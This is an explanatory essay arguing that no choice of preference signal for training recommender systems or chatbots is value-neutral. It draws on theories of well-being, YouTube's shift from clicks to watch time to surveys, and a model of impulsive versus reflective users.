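# Why choosing a preference signal for AI training is not value-neutral

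## What a preference signal is and what it would mean for one to be neutral

A preference signal is a recorded act or answer that a training process treats as evidence of what a person wants. Recommender systems (the software that picks posts, songs and videos for people) and chatbots use signals such as clicks, watch time, star ratings, survey answers, emoji reactions and choices between two answers. A click is a fact, but it takes interpretation to conclude that the person wanted what she clicked on, although engineers have often treated such records as plain facts about users. A number of philosophers and computer scientists argue that nobody can make this interpretation without some view of what is in her interests. If they are right, no choice of signal is free of values.

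Suppose a user named Ruth opens a video app one evening and clicks on a clip about a feud between two singers. The app keeps playing more clips, and she watches for two hours. She gives the last clip two stars out of five. When a survey asks what she would like to see more of, she types "woodworking lessons". The app then shows her two thumbnails side by side, one for an interview with a furniture maker and one for a new clip about the feud, and she picks the feud when asked which she prefers.

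An engineer who wants to train a system on what Ruth wanted now has five records that disagree, and each can mislead. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that people reply to a post because it angers them, click on an item to find out what it is, and watch videos out of temptation. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) warns against treating a rating, such as Ruth's two stars, as one well-defined quantity, because it changes with the wording of the question, the rater's mood, the available reference points and the time since viewing.

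Ruth is fictional, but this kind of disagreement is common. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the topics that 698 users of a news service said interested them with the topics they clicked most. For 77% of users, the single most-clicked topic was one they had declared. The full lists overlapped much less. Of all the topics on either list, an average of about 23% were on both. A short list of interests will overlap poorly with a wide range of clicks even when the two don't conflict, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a system trained on declared interests would probably serve these people different news from one trained on clicks.

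### From a record to a training target

Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, some of whom build these systems at large companies, describe the usual design. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, crude search then cuts the remaining pool, which can run to billions of items, down to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. For each candidate a model predicts how likely this user is to click, share, keep watching and so on. The system combines the predictions into a score, sorts by it, and often reshuffles the top of the list for variety. Teaching slides from the ACM Europe Digital Humanism Summer School (2026) set out much the same sequence. At its simplest the score is a weighted sum:

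score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + …

Here P(click) is the predicted probability of a click, and the weights w are numbers that people at the company choose, or tune towards a goal they have chosen. Suppose the feud clip has a 30% chance of a click from Ruth and a 2% chance of a like, while a woodworking lesson has 12% and 8%. With both weights at 1, the clip scores higher, 0.32 to 0.20. If the company raises the weight on likes to 5, the lesson scores higher, 0.52 to 0.40, even though Ruth has done nothing different.

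In the industry, engagement means measured use of a service, such as clicks, watch time, replies, shares and session length. Stray and colleagues define it as behaviour during normal use of a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else, so what counts as engagement depends on someone's judgment.

A chatbot has no fixed pool of items to sort, so the company uses the signal to train it instead. The company collects judgments on the chatbot's answers, such as a thumbs-up, a heart, or a pairwise comparison, in which a person picks the better of two answers. It trains a second model, the reward model, to predict such judgments for answers that nobody has rated. Then, over many rounds, it adjusts the chatbot to make it more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. When the reward model learns from human judgments, the procedure is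 called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Both kinds of system take a record that is evidence about a person and maximise it. Stray and colleagues note that most metrics are proxies, measurable quantities that designers use in place of what they care about, and the gap between the two can widen once a system optimises for the proxy. If the two hours Ruth spent watching clips were a poor guide to what she wanted, a system trained on viewing time will get better at producing evenings like that one.

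### Preferences and interests

Economists use "preference" for a ranking of options, which they commonly infer from people's choices. A preference inferred this way is called a revealed preference, while a stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) call the assumption that choices reveal preferences "ubiquitous" in models of users.

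Ruth's case doesn't fit neatly into that vocabulary. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (2024) contrasts revealed preferences with considered ones, the choices people would make if they had adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Ashton and Franklin (2022) add preferences about preferences, as with a guilty pleasure, when someone enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. Ruth may likewise enjoy the feud and wish she didn't. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American adults, attributes the gap partly to the economic incentives behind feeds designed for engagement and to users' limited ability to change those feeds. On that account, Ruth's two hours partly reflect the app and not only her preferences.

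Interests are a different matter again. A person's interests are what is good for her, which may or may not match what she chooses or says, and a theory of interests is a view of what makes things good for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry follows a standard division into three kinds of theory, which goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. (*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive map, but Parfit's will do here.)

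Hedonists hold that the best life for Ruth has the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, so they would ask whether she enjoyed her two hours. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which could make her feel that she was writing a great novel while she wrote nothing. Nozick thought plugging in for life would be a big mistake, and many people agree.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The simplest version counts only her present desires, and it fails in cases like that of an angry adolescent who is told he can't go to a nightclub, holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger. More careful versions count her desires about the shape of her whole life, or the desires she would have with full information. Even these versions face John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who is fully informed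 about her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be the best life for her, while others think the example refutes the theory.

Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for Ruth whether or not she desires them. Critics call this élitist. Defenders can reply that an élitist theory may still be true, or they can add autonomy to the list.

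Desire theories of well-being owe much of their current standing to the difficulty of measuring pleasure and pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that these are inside people's heads and hard to compare from one person to the next, so economists began to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, which choices could reveal. By using this convenient data, economists also adopted a theory of what is in people's interests. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that recommender research adopted both the data and the theory. The field defends recommendations as satisfying preferences, they say, but has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate.

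### Six things an AI system could follow

The builders of any AI system that acts for people face the same choice. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six targets and finds a difficulty with each.

| Target | What the system does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | Literalism: King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
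| Expressed intentions | What I intend it to do | My intention may be misinformed, irrational or unethical |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour reveals I prefer | People choose things that harm them, and learn to want little when they have little |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | Builders must correct the preferences they observe, and informed people can still want harmful things |
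| Interests | What is best for me, objectively speaking | Stealing might be in my interest, and the interests of different people conflict |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it | People disagree about the values and about who may pick them |

Ruth's click and her two hours count as revealed preferences. Her survey answer is closer to an instruction, or perhaps to an informed preference if one believes she was thinking more clearly when she typed it.

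Gabriel's case against relying on behaviour is partly technical. Many different goals could explain the same behaviour, so an observer has to assume something about how rational a person is before inferring their goal. Ruth might watch two hours of feud clips because she loves the feud, or because she wanted to stop at half past eight and couldn't. An observer who assumes that people always do what they most want will always infer that she loves the feud, and logging more of her evenings won't correct the mistake, because it comes from the assumption.

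Some researchers have hoped to avoid such decisions by letting machines learn values from large records of human conduct. Gabriel replies that the moral question "simply returns in different guises". Somebody still has to decide whose conduct to learn from, and whether to leave out people whose conduct is plainly unethical. People can also all be mistaken at once, so even a complete record of what they do would not settle what a machine ought to do.

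### Four metrics for a fictional company

*So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) presents the dispute as a play. Gamaface, a fictional firm with three billion users, constantly suggests what they should do next. Its chief executive, Sunny Zuckerbezos, wants a single metric for whether the firm gives users what they really want. Sunny also insists that Gamaface remain a neutral platform that relies on mathematics and user behaviour and forces no notion of the good life on anyone. Three colleagues pitch ideas for the metric.

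Randy Na, a libertarian, proposes using engagement as the preference signal. He reasons that if people keep watching cat videos, then cat videos are what they want. To guard against addiction, he adds a pop-up that occasionally asks users to rate, from 1 to 10, how much they are doing what they most want to be doing. His proposal is a desire theory that counts desires of the moment. But by adding the pop-up, Randy has decided that compulsive choices don't count, even though he has just told the room that nobody gets to decide for anybody else.

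Harald Richter, a user researcher, would have people look back over a timeline of their activity and rate how close each item came to what their ideal self would have done. The system would then minimise regret. Harald also holds a desire theory, but he counts the desires people have when they reflect. Randy objects that it is disrespectful to override a present desire for the sake of an inferred ideal one. Nichola Machian, the firm's ethicist, worries that people regret the life they had without knowing how the other one would have gone.

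Nichola proposes two metrics. The first scores a life against expert guidance. Some conditions that reliably make people miserable, such as loneliness, count against any life, and each user picks a philosopher or religion to supply the rest of the standard. This is close to an objective list theory, except that users choose part of the list. The second metric pools the engagement and regret of similar users with more life experience and uses the result to guide younger ones. It is harder to match to a single theory, because a desire theorist could use it to forecast what Ruth will want at sixty, while an objective list theorist could use it as evidence of what is good for her now. No one in the discussion proposes logging users' moods by the hour, which would be the obvious metric for a hedonist.

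Lyngs and colleagues conclude that "Every metric implicitly embodies particular assumptions about human nature" and ultimately about the good life. They still think that counting clicks or time spent is clearly worse than the alternatives, and they would like users to choose among several ways of inferring their preferences. Their play only illustrates the claim, and they admit to artistic licence. A sceptic could add a fourth colleague whose metric matches no theory of interests, perhaps chosen because it is the easiest to log.

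### Three senses of neutrality

Sunny never explains what a neutral platform would be. Political philosophers have long argued over whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' views of the good life, and Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), distinguishes several things they have meant by "neutral". These distinctions also apply to a company choosing a preference signal.

The company is neutral in aim if it does not set out to make any way of life more or less successful. This is easy, since an engineer can maximise watch time without wanting people to spend their evenings watching videos rather than making things.

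A preference signal is neutral in effect if choosing it neither helps nor harms any way of life. Almost nothing passes this test. Patten observes that even laws protecting basic liberties make it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to flourish than if people were locked into them. Likewise, a feed trained on watch time will favour whatever people watch for a long time.

The choice of a preference signal is neutral in justification if one can defend it without relying on a view of the good life. The claim that this choice is not value-neutral is about this kind of neutrality. It can be true even if engineers do not aim to influence anyone's way of life. It also does not depend on the choice having unequal effects, which would prove very little because every policy has them.

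Patten's own definition of neutral justification is narrower. On that definition, a state breaks neutrality when its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgment about the value of a particular conception of the good. Randy makes no such judgment. He ranks Shakespeare neither above nor below the cats and holds only that people should get what they choose. That is an advantage of his position, but the position still rests on a value. Patten, who defends state neutrality, acknowledges that his own case for it also rests on a value, which is that people should have a fair opportunity to live by the conception of the good they hold. A person can therefore be neutral between ways of living for a reason that is not itself neutral, and the disagreement with Randy is about whether his reason is good enough.

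### The argument, and four questions for any signal

With these distinctions in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. To train a system to give people what they want, its builders must take some records as the target and ignore others or give them less weight.
2. A person's records often conflict.
3. The records by themselves do not settle which of them to trust.
4. So the builders need a reason from outside the records for trusting the ones they pick.
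5. If they present the result as serving users, that reason must include a view of what is good for users, or of whose word on the matter should count.
6. So no choice of signal, presented in that way, is neutral in justification.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Testing the records against each other doesn't avoid it. For instance, we could keep whichever record best predicts what Ruth will be glad of next month, but her report next month is another record, and the test ranks it above the rest. Stray and colleagues describe a common industrial version of this, in which companies train a model to predict survey answers from behaviour. That may well be an improvement, but somebody still had to decide that survey answers should be the standard.

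The difficulty would remain even if the records agreed. Suppose that after a year of watching feud clips, Ruth types "more feud" into the survey. Her records can't show whether this new taste should count as much as her old one. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) credits economists' reliance on preferences with protecting pluralism, but argues that this reliance becomes fragile once AI systems shape the preferences they observe.

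The sceptic's extra colleague is relevant to premise 5. A company may train on clicks because it has so many of them. Stray and colleagues report that behavioural data outnumber survey answers by many orders of magnitude. This reason doesn't depend on any view of what is good for Ruth, but it also gives no ground for calling the clicks what she wants. The argument is therefore a serious objection to a company that describes clicks as its users' wishes, but no objection to one that admits it uses them because they are cheap.

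The last clause of premise 5 is a concession, because someone might follow Ruth's choices out of respect for her without holding any theory of interests. That position seems coherent, and if it is, the bolder claim that every signal presupposes a theory of interests is too strong. The argument still supports the narrower claim that every signal offered as serving users presupposes some value. Stray and colleagues reach roughly the same conclusion when they write that there is "no entirely bottom-up or value-neutral method of ethics". Nor does the conclusion justify paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for her own good, as someone else judges it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can hold a highly élitist view of well-being and still forbid all such interference. Whether following people's choices remains the least presumptuous course is a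 separate dispute.

In practice the values enter through four decisions. Any training target settles all of them, whether or not anyone at the company discussed them.

1. Which acts count? Ruth clicked, watched, rated, answered and chose, and the weights decide how much each matters. A company can change its mind about this, as YouTube did when it moved from clicks to watch time to surveys.
2. At which moment does the system consult the person? Ruth at eight, Ruth at ten and Ruth the next morning may give three different answers, and averaging them is a decision too.
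3. Whose judgments does the system use, and how does it combine them? Most recommenders predict what Ruth will do partly from what other people did, and a chatbot may learn from paid raters who will never meet its users. Simply adding up clicks gives the most say to whoever clicks most.
4. What may overrule the signal? Stray and colleagues ask about a system that can infer that someone has an eating disorder, where research indicates that dieting videos lead to bad outcomes for such people. She asks for dieting videos. They wonder whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, to thwart her. A company that lets nothing overrule the signal has taken a position on her case as well.

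## YouTube's move from clicks to watch time to surveys

YouTube has changed which viewer actions it treats as signs of preference several times, and it has published its reasons. The fullest account is a September 2021 post on YouTube's blog by Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering who had spent over a decade building the recommendation system. Goodrow is describing his employer's work, so the reasons he gives deserve some caution, especially where they flatter the company.

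In 2008, he writes, the system ranked videos by popularity. Someone who mostly watched cooking videos would get the latest sports and music, and most viewing came from searches and shared links rather than recommendations. YouTube then began to compare each viewer's habits with those of similar viewers. A tennis fan might get jazz videos because other people who liked the same tennis videos also enjoyed jazz. Someone building a system like that has to decide what counts as a successful suggestion.

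### What clicks missed

YouTube first measured success by clicks. Goodrow still calls a click a strong indication that a viewer will find a video satisfying, reasoning that people don't click on things they don't want to watch. Measuring success this way treats what a viewer chooses to click as what is good for them. This is a desire theory that counts the viewer's immediate desire on seeing a title and thumbnail.

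In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), Goodrow recalls that when his team used machine learning to maximise clicks, views surged but people hopped from video to video without finishing them. Someone who searched for footage of a recent fight might click on a picture of a punch, find a man in his living room talking about the punch, and try another video. The system would count each of these clicks as a success, even though the videos had disappointed the viewer.

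Suppose she opens four such videos before she finds the fight. She has clicked five times, where a good recommendation would have needed one click. A system that maximises clicks will favour the evening with five, and more click data would only make it better at producing such evenings. To see a problem, the team had to look at what people did after clicking and judge that this mattered more than the click. An analyst might have found from click logs alone that people who hop between videos soon stop visiting, but she would then be judging today's clicks by next month's visits, a standard she could not have got from the logs.

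In March 2012, YouTube announced that its recommendations would give more weight to time watched. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compares recommending videos by clicks to suggesting a television show because many people briefly flipped to its channel. YouTube made the switch on 15 March, and daily views immediately fell by about 20%.

Measured by clicks, the change was a disaster. Goodrow told Business Insider about a creator who had quit his job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading, and who could no longer pay his mortgage. Goodrow panicked until the analytics showed that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising. The rise in watch time shouldn't have reassured him much, since his team had just rebuilt the system to raise it. The steady number of visitors is better evidence, although it shows only that people hadn't left.

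### Time as a measure of value

YouTube may not have needed a new theory of interests to replace clicks with watch time. Someone who clicks on a video mislabelled as a fight is mistaken about what is in it. Even if only present desires count, she wanted to see a fight and didn't get to. In this respect, watch time may simply be a better measure of the same desires.

A few months after the switch, YouTube told creators that if people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". It also said that it now chose suggestions to increase the total time a viewer would spend on the site, including time on videos after the next one. This assumes that the time a person spends on something measures how good it is for her. A viewer who finds the fight immediately, watches it for ten minutes and goes to bed counts for less than one who is still on the site at midnight.

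YouTube also had a commercial reason to prefer watch time. The same post mentions revenue for YouTube's partners, and Business Insider notes that longer viewing leaves room for more advertisements. YouTube may have believed that people spent more time on videos they valued, but it would have had this reason even if it didn't.

*OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, which retells the story from John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*, dates Goodrow's proposal to a September 2011 email. In late 2012 YouTube's leaders set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level at the time, and the company reached it in October 2016. Goodrow (2017), in *You know what’s cool?*, wrote that the milestone "represents the enjoyment" of the videos people make, but hours of viewing can't show whether people enjoyed what they watched.

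### Approval afterwards

Goodrow acknowledges in his 2021 post that not all watch time is equal. As an example, he says he has sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. YouTube didn't want viewers to regret the time they spent watching.

In *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019), a spokeswoman said that YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2016 to focus on satisfaction, which it gauged by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. People familiar with the company's plans also described a newer internal metric called "quality watch time", but as of April 2019 YouTube had not settled how it would work. The company had years of viewing records from an enormous audience by then, but it still had to decide what counted as quality.

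The metric Goodrow describes in 2021 is "valued watchtime". YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and asks why they gave a high or low rating (was it inspirational, or meaningful?). Only four and five stars count:

valued watchtime = total minutes spent on videos that the viewer rates 4 or 5 stars

Ruth's two-star feud clip has no value on this measure, however long she watched it. The measure is based on her approval after watching rather than her choice to click. A desire theorist who trusts reflection over impulse would welcome that change, and so might a hedonist who reads the stars as a report of enjoyment.

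The formula contains other decisions. Suppose Ruth gives three stars to a forty-minute woodworking lesson and five to a three-minute joke. Her valued watchtime is 3 minutes, but it would be 43 if YouTube also counted three-star videos. Goodrow doesn't explain why the cutoff is four stars. Videos above the cutoff are still counted by minutes watched, so one fifty-minute video with four stars outscores ten four-minute videos with five stars each. YouTube still treats more viewing as better, but only when people approve of what they watched.

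The survey also doesn't quite measure what bothered Goodrow, because it asks about individual videos and he regretted a whole evening. Someone can honestly give every video four stars and still wish she had gone to bed. To detect that regret, YouTube would have to ask about the whole evening, or about what the viewer might have done instead.

The best evidence on whether YouTube could have skipped the surveys and studied behaviour more closely comes from *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* by Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Google or Google DeepMind. They analysed more than two million survey responses from a large commercial platform that they don't name, and calculated how much of each item the person had watched or read. People who gave higher ratings had typically finished a larger share of the item, so behaviour does carry some information about satisfaction.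 But people who had finished the same share gave very different ratings. When the researchers trained a recommender partly on predicted ratings, likes also went up and dislikes went down, although they had not targeted either, which suggests that the ratings are more than noise.

Their finding shows that the two records differ, but not which one to trust. An economist who holds that choices reveal preferences could look at the same two million responses and conclude that people misreport their satisfaction. The researchers side with the surveys because they think that what users say about an experience captures something that behaviour leaves out. That assumption is plausible, but it doesn't come from the data.

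### Answers that nobody gave

Few people fill in surveys. On the platform that Christakopoulou and colleagues studied, about 2% of people who received a survey answered it, and only about one engagement record in thousands came with a rating. According to Goodrow, YouTube uses the answers it gets to train a model that predicts how everyone else would have responded. Most of the approval that the system acts on is therefore a model's prediction, not something viewers have expressed.

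YouTube checks the model by holding back some real survey answers and comparing them with the predictions. This is a sensible test for people who answer surveys, but it can't directly show how well the model predicts the satisfaction of people who never do, because they leave no answers to compare. If contented viewers respond more often than bored ones, the model may overestimate satisfaction among the majority who don't respond. Google researchers address this problem in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*.

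The surveys also affect how much the other signals count. Goodrow describes a viewer who shares every video she watches, including those she rates one or two stars. The system learns to discount her shares because YouTube decided to trust survey ratings over shares when the two conflict. YouTube could as easily have discounted her ratings, on the theory that people share what they care about and fill in surveys carelessly.

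### The flat-earth exception

YouTube doesn't always follow the star ratings from its surveys either. Goodrow writes that someone may report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but that YouTube doesn't want to recommend such "low-quality content". Clicks, watch time, surveys, shares and likes can all be "overruled" by the company's responsibility to its community and to society.

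YouTube relies on people other than the viewer. Human evaluators, trained on public guidelines, judge how authoritative a video or channel is. They consider what expertise the subject requires, the speaker's reputation, and whether the video is mainly satire. For health topics, the company also consults certified experts such as doctors. In news and information, YouTube gives more promotion to videos with higher authority scores. Evaluators separately judge whether a video is "borderline", meaning it comes close to breaking YouTube's rules without doing so, and YouTube demotes any video that gets this label. A model trained to imitate the evaluators applies their standards to every video on the site.

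Viewer surveys cannot replace a judgment about which videos are harmful, because people who seek out extremist videos tend to approve of them. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, told Bergen and Shaw that the five latest videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes.

One of Goodrow's reasons for the override is that most viewers don't want borderline videos and many find them upsetting. That may be true, but it is a poor reason to withhold them from the few who give them five stars, because a personalised system can recommend flat-earth videos to the people who like them and not to everyone else.

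Another possible reason is the viewer's own good. One of his examples of misinformation is the claim that orange juice can cure cancer, and a patient who believes it might put off treatment. If YouTube demotes the video for her sake despite her high rating, that is paternalism, but a mild form because she can still search for the video. It may be justified, but it requires YouTube to hold that her health matters more than her satisfaction with what she watched.

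Harm to others is a different kind of reason. Since 2016 YouTube has tried to identify videos that show minors in risky situations and remove them from recommendations. The aim is to protect the children, so it doesn't matter whether the videos satisfy the people who watch them. Preventing harm to others is also part of the reason to act against vaccine misinformation, since a person who refuses a vaccine can infect someone else. A company can act on reasons like these without paternalism or any theory of what is good for the viewer.

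The flat-earth video is harder to place. It is unlikely to injure the viewer or anyone she meets. An objective list theorist might say that she is worse off for believing something false. One could also say that such videos harm others by gradually damaging public trust in science. Goodrow doesn't choose between these explanations. Evaluators consider whether a video is inaccurate, intolerant or potentially harmful, and YouTube combines the results into a single score. Nobody can tell from that score whether the company demoted a video for the sake of its viewers or for the sake of other people.

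YouTube reports that after it began demoting borderline videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching those recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. It leaves the videos on the site because, Goodrow says, there is often no clear consensus on what counts as misinformation, and the answer can depend on a person's perspective and background. He also says that demoting tabloid-style videos raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, and that borderline videos cost YouTube advertising revenue. If those figures are right, the override has been fairly cheap for the company, so they don't show what it would do if responsibility were expensive.

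### Does engagement still govern?

The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit that owns the maker of Firefox, doubts that YouTube has changed as much as it claims. In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested the controls viewers use to reject recommendations. Their 22,722 volunteers donated records of more than 567 million recommended videos. The button for blocking a channel prevented about 43% of unwanted recommendations, while the dislike button prevented 12% and "not interested" 11% (Fudzilla). McCrosky told The New York Times that YouTube should respect people's autonomy and listen to what they say (Tubefilter, 2022).

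YouTube replied that the study ignored how its systems work. In a statement included in TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, a spokesperson said the controls apply to a particular video or channel and don't block an entire topic. Tubefilter adds that the volunteers may not be typical users, because they chose to install Mozilla's software, and that Firefox competes with Google's browser.

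The two sides disagree about what a dislike means, which is as open to interpretation as a click. If Ruth dislikes one feud clip, she may be tired of the feud, or she may just find that presenter annoying. Counting the next feud clip as unwanted depends on her being tired of the feud, while YouTube's defence depends on her objecting only to something in that clip.

Mozilla also makes the broader charge that YouTube still puts engagement before well-being, citing *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019). The paper, by Google engineers, describes a video ranking system with several competing objectives, which Mozilla reads as a trade-off between keeping people on the site and showing them things they will like. The paper is good evidence that engagement still counted in 2019, but it doesn't establish that engagement came first. The weak effect of YouTube's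 feedback buttons doesn't establish that either, since YouTube could ignore dislikes because it trusts its predicted survey answers more.

Later technical work gives YouTube some support. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a ranking system that the company has launched on its watch page, its homepage and Shorts, its short-video format. It solves a problem of this form:

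maximise J₁, subject to J₂ ≥ β₂, J₃ ≥ β₃, and so on

The stated goal here is to maximise J₁, the satisfaction the system expects users to get from the videos they watch, added up over time with later satisfaction counting for less. The other Js are secondary objectives, and each β is a floor below which that objective may not fall. Wu and colleagues don't name the secondary objectives or give the floors, but a high enough floor can matter more than the main goal. If one floor required watch time to stay near its present level, the system could pursue satisfaction only in ways that kept people watching.

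J₁ is also incomplete because it counts only satisfaction from watching YouTube videos. If Ruth closes the app and spends a happy evening at her workbench, that evening adds nothing to the total, except perhaps by making her come back later for another lesson.

YouTube's aims were disputed at a trial in Los Angeles in early 2026, in a suit against YouTube and Meta, the owner of Instagram. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube since she was six, blamed the companies for her mental health problems. Goodrow testified that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" and aims to give people value, according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026). The plaintiff's lawyer confronted him with the billion-hour goal and with features such as autoplay. The jury found that the company had designed its platform to hook young users, and YouTube appealed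 in July, as Scripps News' *YouTube joins appeal for verdict that faulted them for social media addiction* (2026) reports. The verdict shows that the jury did not simply accept the company's description of its aims, but it concerns the design of the whole product, so we can't infer from it how the ranking system weighs a survey answer against an hour of viewing.

YouTube now describes those aims in terms of satisfaction. In early 2026, its help page for creators said the algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". The inputs it listed included a viewer's habits, survey responses, device and time of day. Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, gave more detail in a September 2026 interview on one of YouTube's own channels. He said that no metric is a good indicator of value on its own and that YouTube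 doesn't want to assume all time is valuable. He also said the weights given to different signals vary between people, and for the same person from moment to moment. Time spent may count for more on a television, and a like or dislike for more on a phone, where the button is easier to press. PPC Land, a marketing news site that reported the interview, points out that Beaupré supplied no data and that his interviewer also works for YouTube.

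A system can weight signals differently on different devices without changing the values behind them. If a like is easy to give on a phone and awkward on a television, its absence means less on a television, and the system should allow for that. But it needs a single thing to estimate. Beaupré's answer was long-term value to the user, which YouTube judges by whether people come back and whether they feel the service delivered. These two measures can conflict. If Ruth came back every evening for a month to watch clips that she rated two stars, YouTube would still have to decide whether it had served her well.

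## A model platform that wants only to please its users

YouTube earns money while Ruth watches, which is one easy explanation for a month of two-star evenings. To study how much of the problem would remain without that motive, Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of a platform whose only goal is its users' welfare, but which can observe only their engagement. Even this platform can make its users worse off, because it treats what they do as evidence of what they want.

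Their first example is a guest at a party who stands beside a bowl of potato chips and soon eats nearly all of them. A kind host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl. She may love them, or she may be hoping, even as she eats, that someone will move the bowl. The host could refill a bowl of salad without much worry.

### How the model works

The user in the model has two sides. An impulsive side reacts to the item in front of her, while a reflective side looks ahead and weighs the whole session. She watches one item after another, and four numbers describe what happens:

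- p is the chance that an item hooks her impulsive side. When it does, she goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to stop.
- q is the chance, after each item, that her reflective side still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- v is the average value of an item to her reflective side while it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else she could have done in the time an item takes.

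A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts until her reflective side has had enough, which takes 1/(1−q) items on average, and each of them leaves her better off by v − W. She would then like to leave, but she can't do so until an item fails to hook her. That takes another p/(1−p) items on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the two parts gives:

average session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

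average net value = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

Her reflective side also knows about her impulsive side and decides whether to open the app. She stays away if using it would have negative net value on average.

Suppose Ruth has v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0.5. On average, she wants five clips and watches six. Each of the five is worth 1 to her after subtracting the value of her time, and the extra one leaves her 1 worse off, so her net gain is 4. The platform then tries two changes.

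| | p | q | Average session (items) | Average net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Clips that hook her more often | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Clips that hold her interest longer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 9 |

Both changes lengthen her sessions, but one removes most of her benefit and the other more than doubles it. An engineer who sees only session lengths would count both as improvements.

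As the platform raises p, Ruth's sessions get longer until p reaches 5/6, where they average ten items and she gains nothing from them. Above 5/6 she does better to quit, and her sessions drop to zero items. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the value of p that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. This may be why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the platform's heaviest users.

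Engagement can also be a misleading signal when impulse plays no part. Suppose nothing hooks Ruth, so p is 0, and she chooses between two woodworking series. One is concise, with v at 2 and q at 0.8, so she watches five episodes for a net gain of 5. The other is padded, with v at 1.3 and q at 0.9, so she needs ten episodes to learn what she came for and has a net gain of only 3. This case doesn't depend on dividing Ruth into two sides, so someone who thinks that division is bad psychology still has to accept that a longer session can be a worse one.

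Engagement can still be a useful signal. Maximising it comes close to maximising net value if no item is very hard to stop watching and all items are about equally valuable. But the platform can't tell from session lengths alone whether users keep watching because the items are valuable or because they are hard to stop watching.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying people after their sessions to check whether those who stayed longer were happier. At Ruth's starting point, a ten-clip session is worth about 6.9 to her on average. After the change that hooks her more often, a session of any length is worth only 1. They also suggest counting visitors, since longer sessions among fewer visitors are a warning sign. A platform could also suggest breaks, which should make little difference to someone who still wants more but give someone who is merely hooked a chance to leave.

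The results would still need interpreting. A person who closes the app at a break may have regained control of herself, or the break may have spoiled a pleasant evening.

### Which side of the user counts

The net value in these formulas is net value to the reflective side. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat the reflective side's preferences as her "actual" ones. Items in the model also have a value to the impulsive side. That value determines whether she keeps watching but adds nothing to her welfare.

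Changing this assumption can reverse the verdict. Suppose an analyst counts Ruth's enjoyment of the clips she watches after she has "had enough" at 1.5 per clip. Each of those clips now leaves her 0.5 better off instead of 1 worse off. Her total starts at 5.5 and rises to 7 after the change that hooked her more often. Her behaviour is the same in both analyses, but the analysts disagree about whether a pleasure she wouldn't have chosen on reflection is good for her.

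So a platform that uses the model still has to choose a theory of interests. Instead of a desire theory that counts whatever people choose, it adopts one that counts what they want on reflection, much as Harald did at Gamaface.

The best support for that choice is that Ruth may make it herself. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that recommender systems should learn people's preferences about their own preferences. If Ruth wishes she cared less about the feud, a platform that sides with her reflective self is following her own judgment of her desires. Ashton and Franklin add that such preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what a person wants for lunch, but it won't change her wish to be healthy.

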